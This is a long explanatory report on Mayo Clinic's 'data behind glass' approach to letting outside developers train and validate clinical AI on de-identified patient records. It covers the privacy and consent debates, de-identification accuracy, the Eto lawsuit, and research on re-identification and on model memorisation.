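# John Halamka on "data behind glass" and federated patient data networks for clinical AI

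## Why Halamka wants patient data to stay with the hospital

"Data behind glass" is the name Mayo Clinic, a nonprofit health system based in Rochester, Minnesota, uses for letting outsiders compute on patient records without taking the records away. A company that wants to train an artificial intelligence (AI) system on Mayo's patient data brings its software to a computing environment that Mayo runs. The software works there on de-identified records, in which Mayo has removed, replaced or blurred details that could identify the patient. The company leaves with only a trained model or the answer to a question.

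John Halamka, the idea's chief advocate, is an emergency physician who was chief information officer of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston for more than 20 years. In January 2020 he joined Mayo Clinic as president of Mayo Clinic Platform, the division that gives outside parties access to de-identified data and helps them build products. He believes that developers should train and test clinical AI on real patients' records, and that those records should never leave the control of the hospital or health system that holds them and is responsible for them.

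### What can go wrong with copies

Developing clinical AI requires many patient records. In 2016, Mayo began working with AliveCor, which makes mobile electrocardiogram (ECG) devices, on software to detect high blood potassium, a potentially fatal condition, from the heart's electrical signal. Mayo agreed to give the company more than 2.8 million digital ECGs collected over 20 years of care, STAT reported in *Mayo sharing patient data with firms fuels AI innovation, concern over consent* (2020).

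A hospital that gives a company a copy of its patient data can no longer see who opens it, how well the company protects it, or what other data the company combines it with. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, doesn't protect records that meet its standard for de-identification, but these records may still be re-identified, meaning that someone works out which person they belong to. Maneesh Goyal, Mayo Clinic Platform's chief operating officer, gave an example in MedCity News' *COO of Mayo Clinic Platform Believes De-identified Data Leads to Loss* (2026). If he had been in a car accident and the date was public, a chart that kept the date could be traced to him. Goyal thinks growing computing power makes such matching easier.

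Nigam Shah of Stanford University goes further in Stanford HAI's *De-Identifying Medical Patient Data Doesn’t Protect Our Privacy*, arguing that anyone can easily re-identify such data by combining them with other datasets, and that the only safeguard at present is the recipient's promise not to. Jiang, Liu and colleagues argue in *Paradox of De-identification* (2026) that doctors' free-text notes are especially hard to de-identify, because they hold clues to identity that remain after names and other explicit identifiers are removed. But researchers at Halamka's former hospital consider the current risk of re-identification extremely low, according to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center's *Risks of Sharing De-Identified Health Care Data for Research Purposes Are Low* (2022). Both views may be right, because the low estimate covers only the present, and a hospital cannot take back data it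 has shared if the risk later rises.

### From the storage unit to the nference deal

Mayo's version of the idea grew out of a ten-year partnership with Google, announced in September 2019, under which Mayo would keep its records in Google's cloud. The obvious worry was that Google would read them. A case study in the National Academy of Medicine's *Sharing Health Data* (2022) compares the arrangement to renting a storage unit. The tenant fits a lock that the owner of the warehouse cannot open, and the belongings remain the tenant's. Mayo holds the key, so Google cannot look at the records on its own or combine them with its data on the same people from Search, Gmail, Maps or YouTube.

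That assurance became important in November 2019, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Ascension, a Catholic hospital chain, had been giving Google patient records that included names and birth dates, and that as many as 150 Google employees had access to much of the data. Ascension had reportedly told neither patients nor doctors. In *Mayo Clinic*, the Rochester news site Med City Beat reported Mayo's response that no partner would have independent access to private patient data and that Google's contract barred it from combining Mayo's data with any other. Halamka repeated both points in an interview during his first weeks in the job, *Mayo Clinic's John Halamka Answers Tough Questions About data privacy* (Roth, 2020).

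In the storage unit analogy, the lock keeps Google, the landlord, from entering independently, but Mayo, the tenant, can still let people in. In June 2020 Mayo told STAT that it might allow a few Google employees to see identifiable records in limited circumstances, such as when it needed an engineer's help to combine datasets and could not practically remove the identifiers. "It would be us bringing them in, and we would control their access," Halamka said. The analogy shows who controls access, but not how many people Mayo will admit or what they will see.

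In January 2020 Mayo applied the same principle to a company it did want to admit, nference of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which uses AI to search biomedical data for leads on new drugs. Halamka explained the deal in a Mayo Clinic Platform blog post, *A New Model for Sharing Insights While Protecting Privacy*. Instead of receiving the data, nference would bring its tools into the last of three containers, or locked cloud environments, under Mayo's control. Its software could query the records there for drug discovery, and Mayo would release the answers but not the underlying data.

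Halamka called this "federated learning". Strictly, the term means training one model across several sites by sending model updates, not patient records, between them. The arrangement then involved only one hospital and one body of records, so it did not yet fit that definition. Mayo's executives and their interviewers have used "federated" loosely ever since, often to mean only that the data stay where they are.

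### The privacy argument

Also in January 2020, Andy Danielsen, who chaired Mayo's investment arm, Mayo Clinic Ventures, listed the safeguards for the nference deal in an interview with Roth for *Mayo Clinic Designs Novel Data Privacy Model* (2020). Together, his list and Halamka's post form an argument in five steps.

1. De-identify. Mayo strips out the details that identify patients, and independent experts certify the result.
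2. Keep custody. The de-identified records stay in Mayo's container, and outsiders' software comes to them.
3. Forbid merging. Partners may not pool Mayo's records with other data, such as consumer financial or location data, and they sign a promise not to re-identify anyone.
4. Audit use. Mayo limits each partner's access and can check what the partner does with it.
5. Release only results. A partner takes away an answer, an analysis or a finished algorithm.

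The other steps depend on the hospital keeping custody of the data. Shah's complaint about de-identified data is that only a promise keeps the recipient from learning the patient's name. While a company has its own copy, a ban on merging it with other data is also only a promise. Mayo can enforce the ban if the records stay in the container. Halamka, Cerrato and Krakowski conclude in *Exploring a Federated Approach to Data Management* that because nobody can take data out, nobody can merge them with data held elsewhere.

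This covers merging outside the container. The rule for merging inside it seems to be softer than it appears in Danielsen's list. According to the National Academy of Medicine, collaborators may link Mayo's data to their own, or supplement it, within the controlled environment, and Mayo's policy forbids only combinations that could raise the risk of re-identification. Somebody at Mayo has to judge which combinations those are. Danielsen also credits the federated design with eliminating the possibility of re-identification. That cannot be quite right, because Mayo would then not need a contract in which partners promise not to attempt it.

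Halamka opposes a central national or global database on similar grounds. In CXOTalk's *Data and AI Improve Patient Outcomes at the Mayo Clinic* (2024), he said that "a centralized, aggregated anything will never happen" because of problems with trust, policy, privacy and logistics. Many countries also forbid patient data to leave their borders. So each hospital in Mayo's network keeps its own records and keys, and none can open another's container. Halamka added that spreading the data over many clouds makes the "attack surface" smaller. That term usually means the points where an intruder might get in, and a network of many hospitals has more of those than a single database. A better argument for the design is that it reduces the loss from any one break-in.

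### From "perfect balance" to "best option"

In the nference post Halamka described the design as "the perfect balance of agility, innovation, and privacy protection", and wrote that he had never worked with one that had so many safeguards against leaks. Within about a year his tone was more cautious. In April 2021 Mayo hosted a conference of more than 80 privacy experts, and in *Health Data Privacy Gets the Attention It Deserves* Halamka and Cerrato reported the attendees' view that de-identification, encryption and similar techniques are all imperfect, so hospitals need several layers of protection. By September 2023 Halamka and colleagues conceded that no perfect system exists for giving access to health data while protecting patients' rights, but called the federated approach "the best option we have".

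That claim is weaker and easier to defend. It is also comparative, so it depends on the alternatives. Data behind glass plainly gives the hospital more control than sending copies to companies does. The comparison leaves out a third option, in which a hospital doesn't open old records to companies until it has asked the patients.

In a 2025 keynote, which Souers summarized in *Dr. John D. Halamka Keynote Address*, Halamka repeated that Mayo neither sells nor ships data, and that innovators come into a secure environment to build and test their tools. By May 2026, in KFF's *What AI Can Do — And What It Can’t* (2026), he was describing work on "sovereign AI" with eight countries, drawing on hundreds of millions of records. The term usually means AI that a country develops and controls for itself. Keeping data with its custodian began as one hospital's privacy safeguard, and it is now also the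 condition on which governments will take part.

In February 2026, Goyal told MedCity News that the common practice of removing identifiers to HIPAA's standard is "not sufficient to protect the patient data", because of what computers can now work out. He said Mayo de-identifies data more thoroughly than that and also lets no data leave its control. If Goyal is right about computing power, de-identification will protect patients less each year, and the argument will depend more on the hospital keeping control of the data.

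The fifth step is also in some doubt. In June 2026 Mayo Clinic announced that it was developing a large medical AI model with Microsoft, using de-identified clinical data. Mayo will own the model, and Microsoft plans to offer it to organizations worldwide through its cloud service. Mayo did not say where the training would run. If it runs in Mayo's own container, the deal follows the rule, since a trained model counts as a result. But Halamka's example of a result in 2020 was the answer to a question about drug discovery, and a general medical model trained on the records of millions of patients is a much larger thing to release.

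### The hospital's control and the patient's consent

These safeguards limit what outsiders can do with the records, but even stronger ones would not settle whether Mayo may give outsiders access without asking the patients.

When STAT questioned Mayo in June 2020, 16 companies had gained access to de-identified patient data through licensing deals over the previous two years. Mayo had not notified the patients or asked them to consent to the products being developed. It declined to share the contracts or to name eight of the companies, which had not agreed to disclosure. The deals had brought in less than $5 million, compared with Mayo's annual revenue of more than $13 billion, but Mayo could also profit later as the companies grew. It had taken a stake in AliveCor in 2017.

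Kayte Spector-Bagdady, a bioethicist and lawyer at the University of Michigan, told STAT that patients worry that somebody will identify them by combining their records with other data, such as phone locations, and that hospitals and companies will profit from their data. Data behind glass addresses the first concern but not the second. Spector-Bagdady believes that "if your data and biospecimens are valuable, they are yours", and that using them without permission, or making money from them and giving nothing back, fails to respect patients even if no one identifies them.

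Spector-Bagdady's own university, Michigan, had decided that the standard form patients sign when they come for care does not justify commercial use of their data, even de-identified, and banned such sharing. She did not object to commercial partnerships if the hospital could tell patients about them first. The ban is a serious limitation because it makes years of existing records unavailable to companies. A similar ban would limit Mayo even more, because its data go back more than 150 years, as Kula notes in *Platform Powers Answers* (2024), and it cannot ask patients who have died for permission.

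Danielsen replied for Mayo that patients had entrusted it with their data, and that it therefore had "a moral and ethical obligation" to use the data, both alone and with companies, to advance care. He also acknowledged that the consents in use were several years old and that society's idea of privacy keeps changing. A group of executives, physicians and lawyers was considering more specific disclosures and a right to opt out in certain cases. Halamka replied that sharing the insight without the data "seems more reasonable", which addresses privacy but not consent.

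In 2024, a CXOTalk audience member asked Halamka how patients who had agreed to research would react on finding that Mayo was monetizing their data. He answered that Mayo never sells data. Its privacy notice tells patients that it would like to use anonymized records to produce new knowledge, and they can opt out at any time. About 3,000 of 10 million had done so.

That is three patients in ten thousand. Such a low refusal rate would be strong evidence of approval only if the other patients knew what they could have refused, and the notice mentioned "new knowledge" but did not list companies and products. Mayo "never sells" the data only in the narrow sense that no buyer takes the records away. It has earned license fees from access to them, and by 2026 drug companies were paying subscriptions to Orchestrate, a Mayo program for research on the same data.

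In 2021 Halamka and Cerrato expected patients to get consent choices that depend on how their data is used and who gets access, but three years later Halamka still described a plain opt-out. Goyal's description in HealthTech's *Q&A* (2026) suggests why Mayo might be in no hurry to offer finer choices. He said Mayo wanted a consent model "built for maximal value extraction", by which he meant that patients get better care from data that would otherwise go unused. Goyal judges a consent policy by how much good use it permits, while Spector-Bagdady judges it by what the patient knew beforehand, and keeping the data in a container does not resolve that disagreement.

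### Who decides on access

When patients do not decide case by case, other bodies must, and the National Academy of Medicine describes the ones at Mayo. A task force called "One Table", drawn from several stakeholder groups, reviews requests for access to the data. It reports to Mayo's board of governors, which also takes part in the decisions. The Google partnership also has a joint steering committee, which sets the technical and policy controls on access and auditing. Mayo's leaders admit that so many layers slow the process.

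In 2021 Mayo created a board of patients, the Health Data and Technology Advisory Board, or DaTA Board. Mayo had told STAT in 2020 that it was launching a patient committee to "vet" data deals, but the DaTA Board only advises. Its members give their opinions on how AI projects and data sharing, including the Google partnership, may affect patients and the community, while One Table and the governors handle the requests. At the time of the case study, the board had 11 members, all Mayo patients living around Rochester, although Mayo also draws many patients from Arizona and Florida.

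Mayo therefore both decides whether to admit a company and gains from admitting it, so it matters a great deal how Mayo treats objections from its own staff. That treatment is one of the issues in a lawsuit that Traci Tamiko Eto, a former research director, filed in July 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Former Mayo Clinic research director sues system over alleged retaliation* (2026).

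## How patient records are de-identified

HIPAA gives hospitals two ways to de-identify records. Under Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 categories of identifiers, including names, phone numbers and medical record numbers. Dates tied to the patient, such as birth, admission and discharge, can keep only the year, according to the rule's text quoted by Paubox, a seller of secure email for healthcare. Under expert determination, a qualified statistician studies the data and certifies that the risk of re-identification is very small. The US health department acknowledges that some risk remains under either method, according to the technology vendor IntuitionLabs.

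Mayo uses expert determination. According to the National Academy of Medicine, when Mayo began de-identifying its records in 2020, it found cases in which someone could identify the patient from a combination of details, even without the 18 identifiers. It therefore set its own stricter test and had an outside expert certify the result. Expert determination also suits AI better because of the rule on dates. A model meant to predict which patients will return to the hospital within 30 days can't learn much from records that give only the year.

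### Ten patients who look alike

Mayo started with its structured data, the labeled fields for diagnoses, medications, allergies, laboratory results and demographics. Software and people redacted this data from January to April 2020. Mayo judged the result by "bin size", the minimum number of people in the database whom a record must fit. After studying privacy law in the United States and abroad, it chose a bin size of 10. Computer scientists call this k-anonymity, with k equal to 10.

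In a hypothetical database, four patients are 83-year-old women from the same small town. Each woman's record could belong to any of the four, which is too few for it to count as de-identified. Mayo can fix this by making either the age or the location less specific.

| Details kept | Patients who match | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, 83, town | 4 | Fails |
| Woman, 80 to 84, town | 13 | Passes |
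| Woman, 83, county | 17 | Passes |

Either change removes detail that some researchers need. Researchers who study aging would rather give up the town, while those who study local pollution would rather give up the exact age.

A neighbor who knows this woman's sex, age and town, and knows that she is in the database, would have a one in ten chance of picking her record from ten matching ones. The chance is usually much lower, because most bins are larger than the minimum and an outsider often won't know whether she was ever a Mayo patient. But one in ten is not "very small", so the expert must base the certificate on more than the bin size.

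The rule also prevents identification only through the fields that Mayo counts. If the neighbor remembers that the woman broke her hip and is allergic to penicillin, and only one of the 13 records shows both, the neighbor has found her record. Mayo can't fix this by counting every field, because almost every patient has a unique long history of test results and prescriptions, so hardly any record would pass. Mayo has to decide which facts an outsider might plausibly know, and the National Academy of Medicine's account doesn't list the ones Mayo chose. And if all 13 women have dementia, the neighbor learns the woman's diagnosis without knowing which record is hers.

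Researchers have used outside knowledge of this kind to re-identify patients in real data. Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards*, cite a test on hospital discharge records from Washington State, which gave the hospital, diagnosis and attending physician but no names or addresses. News reports were enough to match 35 of 81 named patients to their records. Patients whose hospital stays make the news are not typical, and they are the easiest for a stranger to look up.

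### Finding identifiers in clinical notes

Doctors' notes took Mayo from April to August 2020, and the program's leaders admitted that notes were much harder to de-identify. A note might describe the patient as "this senator" or as a star quarterback of a named team, which a list of names wouldn't catch. Halamka and Cerrato's *Identifying the Best De-Identification Protocols* gives the examples of a phone number typed as "80055 51212" and a birth date typed as "2104Febr". Software that expects the usual format may miss these, though a person can decode them.

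Mayo's de-identification tool came from nference, the company it had given access to its data that January. *Building a best-in-class automated de-identification tool for electronic health records* (Murugadoss, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2021) describes how the tool works. Halamka is one of the paper's 11 authors.

The software first splits each note into sentences. In 104 million Mayo notes, the 1,600 most common sentences made up about a third of all sentences. People checked these by hand, and the software leaves them unchanged so that it doesn't mistake routine medical wording for a person's name.

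Separate deep-learning models then search the remaining sentences for personal names, organizations, locations and ages. The developers trained them on 61,800 sentences in which people had marked the identifiers. Unlike a dictionary, the models use the surrounding words, so they can learn that "Glasgow" is a place in "visited his family in Glasgow" and a medical term in "his Glasgow Score was 6".

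Fixed rules handle text that follows a pattern, such as dates, phone numbers, email addresses and doctors' electronic signature lines. The software also compares the note with the name and address in the patient's file. This combination of models and rules is called an ensemble. In nference's version, the software treats a word as an identifier if any one component flags it, which catches more identifiers but also removes more harmless words.

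Finally, the software swaps each identifier for an invented one of the same kind. "Ms. Lopez" becomes "Ms. Hernandez", and a patient number becomes random digits of the same length. A name always gets the same replacement within one patient's records, so a reader can still follow them, but it gets a different replacement in another patient's records.

The software shifts all of a patient's dates by the same number of days, chosen at random for each patient. If surgery on March 5 moves to February 27, an infection on March 12 moves to March 6, so the two events are still a week apart. The shift prevents the match in Goyal's example of a car accident whose date is public. It also removes the true calendar dates, which makes it harder to study influenza or heat waves. The intervals between dates can still identify a patient. Somebody who knew that a public figure had entered the hospital three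 times, 41 and then 113 days apart, could search for that pattern despite the shift.

### How many identifiers get through

Murugadoss and colleagues tested the software on 10,000 randomly chosen Mayo notes. Six nurses had marked the identifiers in these notes, with at least two checking each sentence. The software found 99.4% of the identifiers (its recall), and 96.7% of its detections were real identifiers (its precision). On the same notes, the best older tool found 93.3% of the identifiers, and Philter, a widely used one, found 91.8%.

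A recall of 0.994 means that 6 in every 1,000 identifiers stay in the text. Each identifier is a word or phrase, and a note can contain many, so the share of notes with a miss is much higher. The software missed at least one identifier in 637 of the 10,000 notes, or about one in 16. At that rate, about 6.6 million of the full collection's 104 million notes would still contain a real identifier.

Most of the misses were clinic locations, dates, and the names or initials of doctors and nurses, few of which would identify a patient. In a typical miss, the software found the name of a building but missed the room number.

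The invented replacements also help hide identifiers the software missed. If the software blacked out the names it found, any name still visible would be real, but when a missed name sits among hundreds of invented ones, a reader doesn't know which are real. Murugadoss and colleagues cite evidence that when recall is high, human readers pick out the real identifiers no better than chance. They add that under highly controlled conditions, a machine-learning system has done better by imitating the de-identification software and stripping out the replacements. Missed identifiers may also be easier to spot than randomly chosen ones, because many were missed for being misspelled or oddly abbreviated.

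*Scaling text de-identification using locally augmented ensembles* (Murugadoss, Killamsetty and colleagues, 2024), which Halamka also co-wrote, reports the developers' test of the system on 15,716 notes from Duke University's hospitals. The models trained at Mayo had a recall of 0.989. When the team added dictionaries of Duke's own clinics, doctors and patients, recall rose to 0.996.

This is a good result, because such software often performs poorly on notes from a new source. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a model that was trained on one standard set of notes and found only 39% of the names in a different collection, where dictionary tools found 97%. This suggests that each partner hospital in Mayo's network needs its own dictionaries.

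In the Duke test, the software missed the patient's own name six times. The missed names were initials, a misspelling, a nickname and first names that are also ordinary words, such as "Will". Dividing six by the 14,631 patients in the sample gives the reported 0.0004 likelihood of a leaked patient name. But a patient's risk depends on their whole file, and the sample had roughly one note per patient, while Duke's archive has about 400. At the same rate per note, some form of the patient's name would remain in about 38,000 of the archive's 100 million notes. The real number is probably lower, because the sample favored long notes with many identifiers.

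Seven of the 2021 paper's 11 authors worked for nference and had a financial interest in it, and an eighth was a paid consultant to Mayo. Halamka declared no conflict of interest, though the paper discloses that Mayo and nference might both profit from a successful outcome. The 2024 paper's disclosures are similar but add Duke and a pending patent application. The two hospitals' notes and the 2024 system's code aren't public, so outsiders can't repeat the tests. However, nference also ran its software on a public set of 515 notes, where recall was 0.992.

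A recall score counts only the identifiers that human annotators marked, and annotators miss some too. Palacios and colleagues ran eight large language models on 100 cancer notes from Texas Children's Hospital, in which trained annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers. The models flagged another 414 possible identifiers. An expert reviewed 49 of these, from the ten notes where models and annotators disagreed most, and found that all 49 were real. Many were local shorthand, such as "TCH" for the hospital. These notes were not a random sample, so the other 365 may include false alarms. Still, Mayo's nurses could have overlooked similar shorthand, and in about a quarter of the software's errors the nurses had disagreed over whether the word was an identifier. The figure of 0.994 may therefore be somewhat too high.

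In the same study, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 96.0% of the marked identifiers. A de-identification system built at Stanford found 75.9%, but it ran without its usual list of each patient's details. In 2024, the nference team found that language models did clearly worse than its own software. Nobody has published a test of the 2026 models against nference's system on the same notes, so it isn't clear which is now better.

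### What a language model can infer from the rest

Even if the software found every identifier, the note would still contain other clues to the patient's identity. Murugadoss and colleagues state that their 2021 study does not address the risk that a patient could be re-identified from the meaning of the text. Jiang and colleagues tested that risk on 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients at NYU Langone, a large hospital in New York.

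They removed the identifiers with Philter, then trained a small language model to guess six facts about the patient from the remaining text: sex, neighborhood, the year and month of the note, whether the patient lived in a richer or poorer area, and whether their insurance was public or private. They looked up the guesses in a database of patients and picked one of the matching people at random. The attack succeeded if that person was the patient.

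At its best, the attack succeeded for 0.34% of notes, about one in 300. Guessing the most common answer for each fact succeeded at most 0.0091% of the time, so using the model made the attack about 37 times as effective. The team also scored how well a model could predict the patient's neighborhood, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The score was 82.8 with complete notes, 78.4 with de-identified notes, and 58.6 with the diagnosis alone, so removing the identifiers took away very little of the information the model used.

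Some of these results are less alarming than they look. The model guessed the patient's sex correctly more than 99.7% of the time, but sex is not among Safe Harbor's 18 categories, and any "she" in a note reveals it. The attacker in the experiment had a database of the complete patient population, which a real attacker would rarely have. Philter missed 8% of the identifiers in Mayo's test, so the NYU model may have relied partly on identifiers that Philter failed to remove.

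Other features of the experiment make the risk look smaller than it could be. The model had 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), which is tiny by 2026 standards. It used six broad facts, while a determined attacker would also use details such as a rare disease, an unusual job or a social media post. Jiang and colleagues call their figure a conservative lower bound for that reason, but it is a lower bound only for an attacker who already has the database.

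The 0.34% figure can't be applied directly to Mayo, which has millions of patients, because more people match the same six facts in a larger population. Date shifting would also make guesses about the month unreliable, unless the text mentioned something seasonal. But shifting dates and replacing names don't hide a diagnosis or a hobby, and if a hospital removed those details too, the records would have little research value.

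*Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling* (2025) uses language models to fill in the words that de-identification has masked. Its clinical notes were synthetic, so it can't measure the risk to real patients. It proposes that whoever prepares the documents should first run such an attack to see what it recovers. Mayo could do this with its own notes, and publishing the result would answer critics better than another recall score.

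Goyal told MedCity News that Mayo had de-identified about 28 of its roughly 100 petabytes of data by February 2026. He also said that removing identifiers is not enough, which is consistent with the NYU result. The attack requires comparing the notes with a list of real patients, and the container is designed to keep the two separate.

### The Eto lawsuit

Eto joined Mayo in December 2023 to bring its research into line with federal rules on AI, and she sued in federal court in Minnesota on July 6, 2026. Her complaint alleges that in early 2024 she warned supervisors that certain de-identification processes at Mayo Clinic Platform had not gone through proper internal review, according to MPR News' *Lawsuit alleges Mayo Clinic cuts corners with AI*. DHInsights' *Whistleblower lawsuit claims Mayo Clinic’s AI puts patient data, safety at risk* (2026) reports that Mayo used these processes when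 sharing data with "global providers", and that Eto says they should have gone to the institutional review board, the committee that protects people who take part in research.

Eto alleges that nobody disputed her reading of the rules, and that she was told another review "would jeopardize the pace on ongoing research projects" and cost Mayo its competitive advantage. MPR News attributes that reply to her supervisor, while DHInsights attributes the objection about speed to the review board's senior chair. If DHInsights is right, the allegation is more serious, because it was the chair's job to insist on review.

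The de-identification could have been sound even without the review, because the outside expert's certificate is a separate check. Press accounts of the complaint mention no re-identified patients. MedCity News, however, summarizes the complaint as alleging "mishandled patient data during de-identification processes", a stronger charge than a skipped review.

Mayo told Fierce Healthcare that it conducts its research "in accordance with applicable laws and regulations" and respects patients' privacy. It would not comment on the litigation and did not mention de-identification in its statement. Eto is suing over retaliation, under the False Claims Act and laws on disability and medical leave. A judge or jury could decide whether Mayo punished her for complaining without deciding whether the review board should have seen the de-identification process.

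Mayo has asked the court to dismiss the case, according to Paubox, which cites the Rochester *Post Bulletin*. News coverage had reported no ruling by early December 2026.

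## How outside developers train and test models on the data

In January 2020, in his Mayo Clinic Platform post on the nference deal, Halamka described three containers, each with a single purpose.

| Purpose | Records inside | Who or what works there | What may leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving the de-identification software | Identified | Selected data scientists | The software, but no data |
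| Running that software | Identified | Mayo's finished software | De-identified records, which go to the partners' container |
| Running partners' applications | De-identified | Outside companies' software | Answers and insights |

Records cross a boundary only once, after Mayo has de-identified them. A few outsiders may see identified records before that, because the data scientists who improve the software can come from other organizations. Mayo limits and audits their access, trains them in its policies and holds them to the same requirements as its own staff.

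### From approved patients to a checked result

Mayo Clinic Platform's 2023 white paper, *Data Behind Glass*, sets out the rules for customers such as a company that wants to predict which liver transplant patients will later have a heart attack or another serious cardiac event. The rules also cover Mayo Clinic Platform_Connect (Connect), the network through which partner hospitals make their de-identified data available.

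Mayo first approves the cohort, the group of patients whose records the company may use, and reviews the company's code before letting it in. The company's staff then log in to a workspace, where they can combine Mayo's tools with their own programs and open-source ones. They can train a model there but can't bring data in or take data out.

It isn't clear how much of a record the staff can see. According to the white paper, customers can view individual de-identified records but not remove them. But in February 2026, Goyal told MedCity News that "no individual patient record is visible". Mayo may have tightened the rule in between, or Goyal may have been describing only Orchestrate, the program for drug companies. The difference matters because export controls can't stop someone who sees a record from remembering it or photographing the screen. An employee could also recognize a patient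 from an unusual illness or job without removing any data from the container.

Accounts of Mayo's rules on mixing data also differ. The company might want to add readings from a heart monitor it sells. The policy that the National Academy of Medicine described in 2022 might allow this, but under the white paper's rules, the company's contract would forbid combining Mayo's data with any other data, "regardless of environment". The white paper is the better guide to the current rule because it is later and comes from Mayo itself.

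Mayo does link data itself, though. *Mayo Clinic Platform Standardizes Cancer Data to Speed Up Trials* (Pennic, 2026) lists tokenization across health systems among Mayo's plans for later that year. Tokenization replaces a patient's identifying details with a code. Hospitals that calculate the code the same way can match their records of a patient without revealing the patient's name. Researchers then see more of the patient's care, but the longer record also makes the patient easier to identify.

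The company can export only aggregated results, in a reporting format that Mayo controls. Mayo checks every export against a minimum threshold, which its de-identification experts review regularly. The white paper doesn't give the threshold. If it were ten patients, the company could report that 41 of 312 patients had a cardiac event, but not the age and diagnosis of any one patient.

Mayo also has to compare exports with each other. Suppose a second table shows 40 events among the 311 patients who live outside a certain town. Both tables pass the threshold, but subtracting one from the other shows that the only patient from that town had a cardiac event.

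These checks suit tables better than trained models. A model consists largely of weights, numbers set during training that determine its output. The white paper permits exports of aggregated results and doesn't mention weights, but models do leave the platform. Steve Bethke, a vice president at Mayo Clinic Platform, said in TechTarget's *Exploring Mayo Clinic's digital health innovation platform* that "the solution can be taken out, but the data doesn't leave". Mayo hasn't explained how a threshold designed for groups of patients would apply to millions of weights.

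### Testing a finished model

A company that already has a model may only want to validate it, which means testing it on patients whose records were not used to train it. The company then also has a model to protect, because anyone who obtained it could copy it. Mayo Clinic Platform offers two ways to validate a model.

Normally, the company keeps its model and the hospital keeps its records. Their systems exchange encrypted messages about parts of the model and subsets of the data, and the company receives a report on the model's performance. Neither side can view what the other owns. Mayo promises that "complete copies" of the model and data never change hands, but that promise doesn't specify how much of each does.

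In limited cases, the company sends Mayo the whole model in encrypted form. Mayo tests it without being able to view it, returns the report and then securely disposes of the model.

The white paper says that "unique cryptographic methods" allow the model to stay with its developer, but doesn't name them. One candidate is software from TripleBlind, a company that Mayo has backed financially. According to *Mayo Clinic Researchers to Validate Interoperability of Encrypted Algorithms* (Pennic, 2020), Mayo researchers were preparing in December 2020 to test TripleBlind's tools for running encrypted algorithms on encrypted data. In January 2023, TripleBlind (2023) announced that its software enabled Mayo's validation service to test models without exposing the developer's intellectual property. The white paper appeared the same year but doesn't mention TripleBlind.

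Outside experts can't judge the promise of secrecy without knowing which method is used. Some methods compute on data that stay encrypted, so their security depends on mathematics. Others briefly decrypt the data inside a sealed part of a computer chip, so users have to trust the chip's maker.

### Visiting the data and federated learning

In the process described so far, the developer visits the data. In federated learning, hospitals send model updates to a central server, which combines them and returns the improved model for another round. The standard rule, federated averaging, gives more influence to hospitals with more patients:

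w = Σ (n_k / n) w_k

Here w_k is the value that hospital k has learned for one of the model's weights, n_k is its number of patients, n is the total number of patients, and w is the new shared value. Suppose three hospitals with 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 patients arrive at values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. The shared value is

(0.1 × 0.2) + (0.3 × 0.4) + (0.6 × 0.5) = 0.44.

A simple average would be about 0.37. The server does the same calculation for every weight in the model.

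In a September 2023 post, Halamka and colleagues did not distinguish between the two designs. They wrote that Connect works by sending weights to a central server, but also described outsiders bringing their tools into Mayo's container. Goyal defined "federated learning" differently, telling MedCity News that it means sending a question to several data sets and getting back an aggregated answer, which doesn't require training a model.

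In the published examples, developers work where the data is held. In *Launching Insights*, Yu, Hu and colleagues (2025) report four projects they carried out in Mayo's workspaces. Halamka and Goyal are co-authors. Two of the projects used deep learning, one to predict cardiac events after liver transplants and the other to predict which patients with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's disease. The researchers selected records with database queries and analyzed them in the workspace, and they did not average model weights between hospitals.

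All the authors worked at Mayo, so the paper doesn't show how an outside company would fare. It also gives no accuracy figures for either model. Because of the export rule, the team can't release the underlying records, so other scientists would need access to Mayo's environment to check the results. The workspaces let users manage code on GitHub, an outside website, so Mayo needs to check that no patient data leave with the code.

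*Mayo Clinic and Mercy expand data collaboration* (Iversen, 2026) reports that developers can also analyze combined records from Mayo and Mercy, a Midwestern hospital system, within Mayo's infrastructure. This arrangement also follows the visiting design.

### What a trained model can remember

The main technical objection to data behind glass is that a model's weights leave the container and may contain details from the patient records used to train it. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested this by further training language models on 10,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health System. The models became better at diagnosis but also reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected health information from the records. The researchers also read 200 outputs and found 98 cases of other potentially sensitive information, including diagnoses, treatments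 and family relationships.

Mayo's de-identification would make some of these leaks harmless, because a model trained on its notes would mostly repeat invented names and shifted dates. But the model could repeat any real identifiers the software missed, along with the diagnoses and treatments that remain in the notes.

Developers often remove duplicate passages from training data to reduce memorization. *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) reports that the usual methods leave near-copies in place, and that a near-copy can contribute up to 0.8 times as much to memorization as an exact copy. Hospital records contain many near-copies because doctors often reuse an earlier note and change a few lines.

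Models trained on coded records, which list diagnoses, drugs and test results without free text, seem to reveal less. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) tested how well such a model predicted infectious diseases, substance abuse and mental health conditions. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the model scored between 55 and 62 when given only demographic details such as age, and between 72 and 75 when given the first 50 codes from a patient's record.

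A good model should make better predictions when it has more medical information, so the higher scores don't prove that the model memorized any patient's data. In one case it predicted HIV from a very low count of certain immune cells, as a doctor might. In another, it predicted alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old when the prompt contained little more than a history of falls. The researchers flagged that prediction as possible memorization, although falls are a common sign of heavy drinking.

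In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) compared a model's predictions for patients in its training data with its predictions for other patients, to separate memorisation from medical inference. They trained the model on the coded records of 228,508 patients. Given a long stretch of a patient's history, it predicted what came next only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points better for the training patients. They also gave it short histories of patients with depression, leaving out the diagnosis. It produced the diagnosis in 16.4% of attempts for training patients and 16.8% for the others, so it showed no sign of having memorised who had depression.

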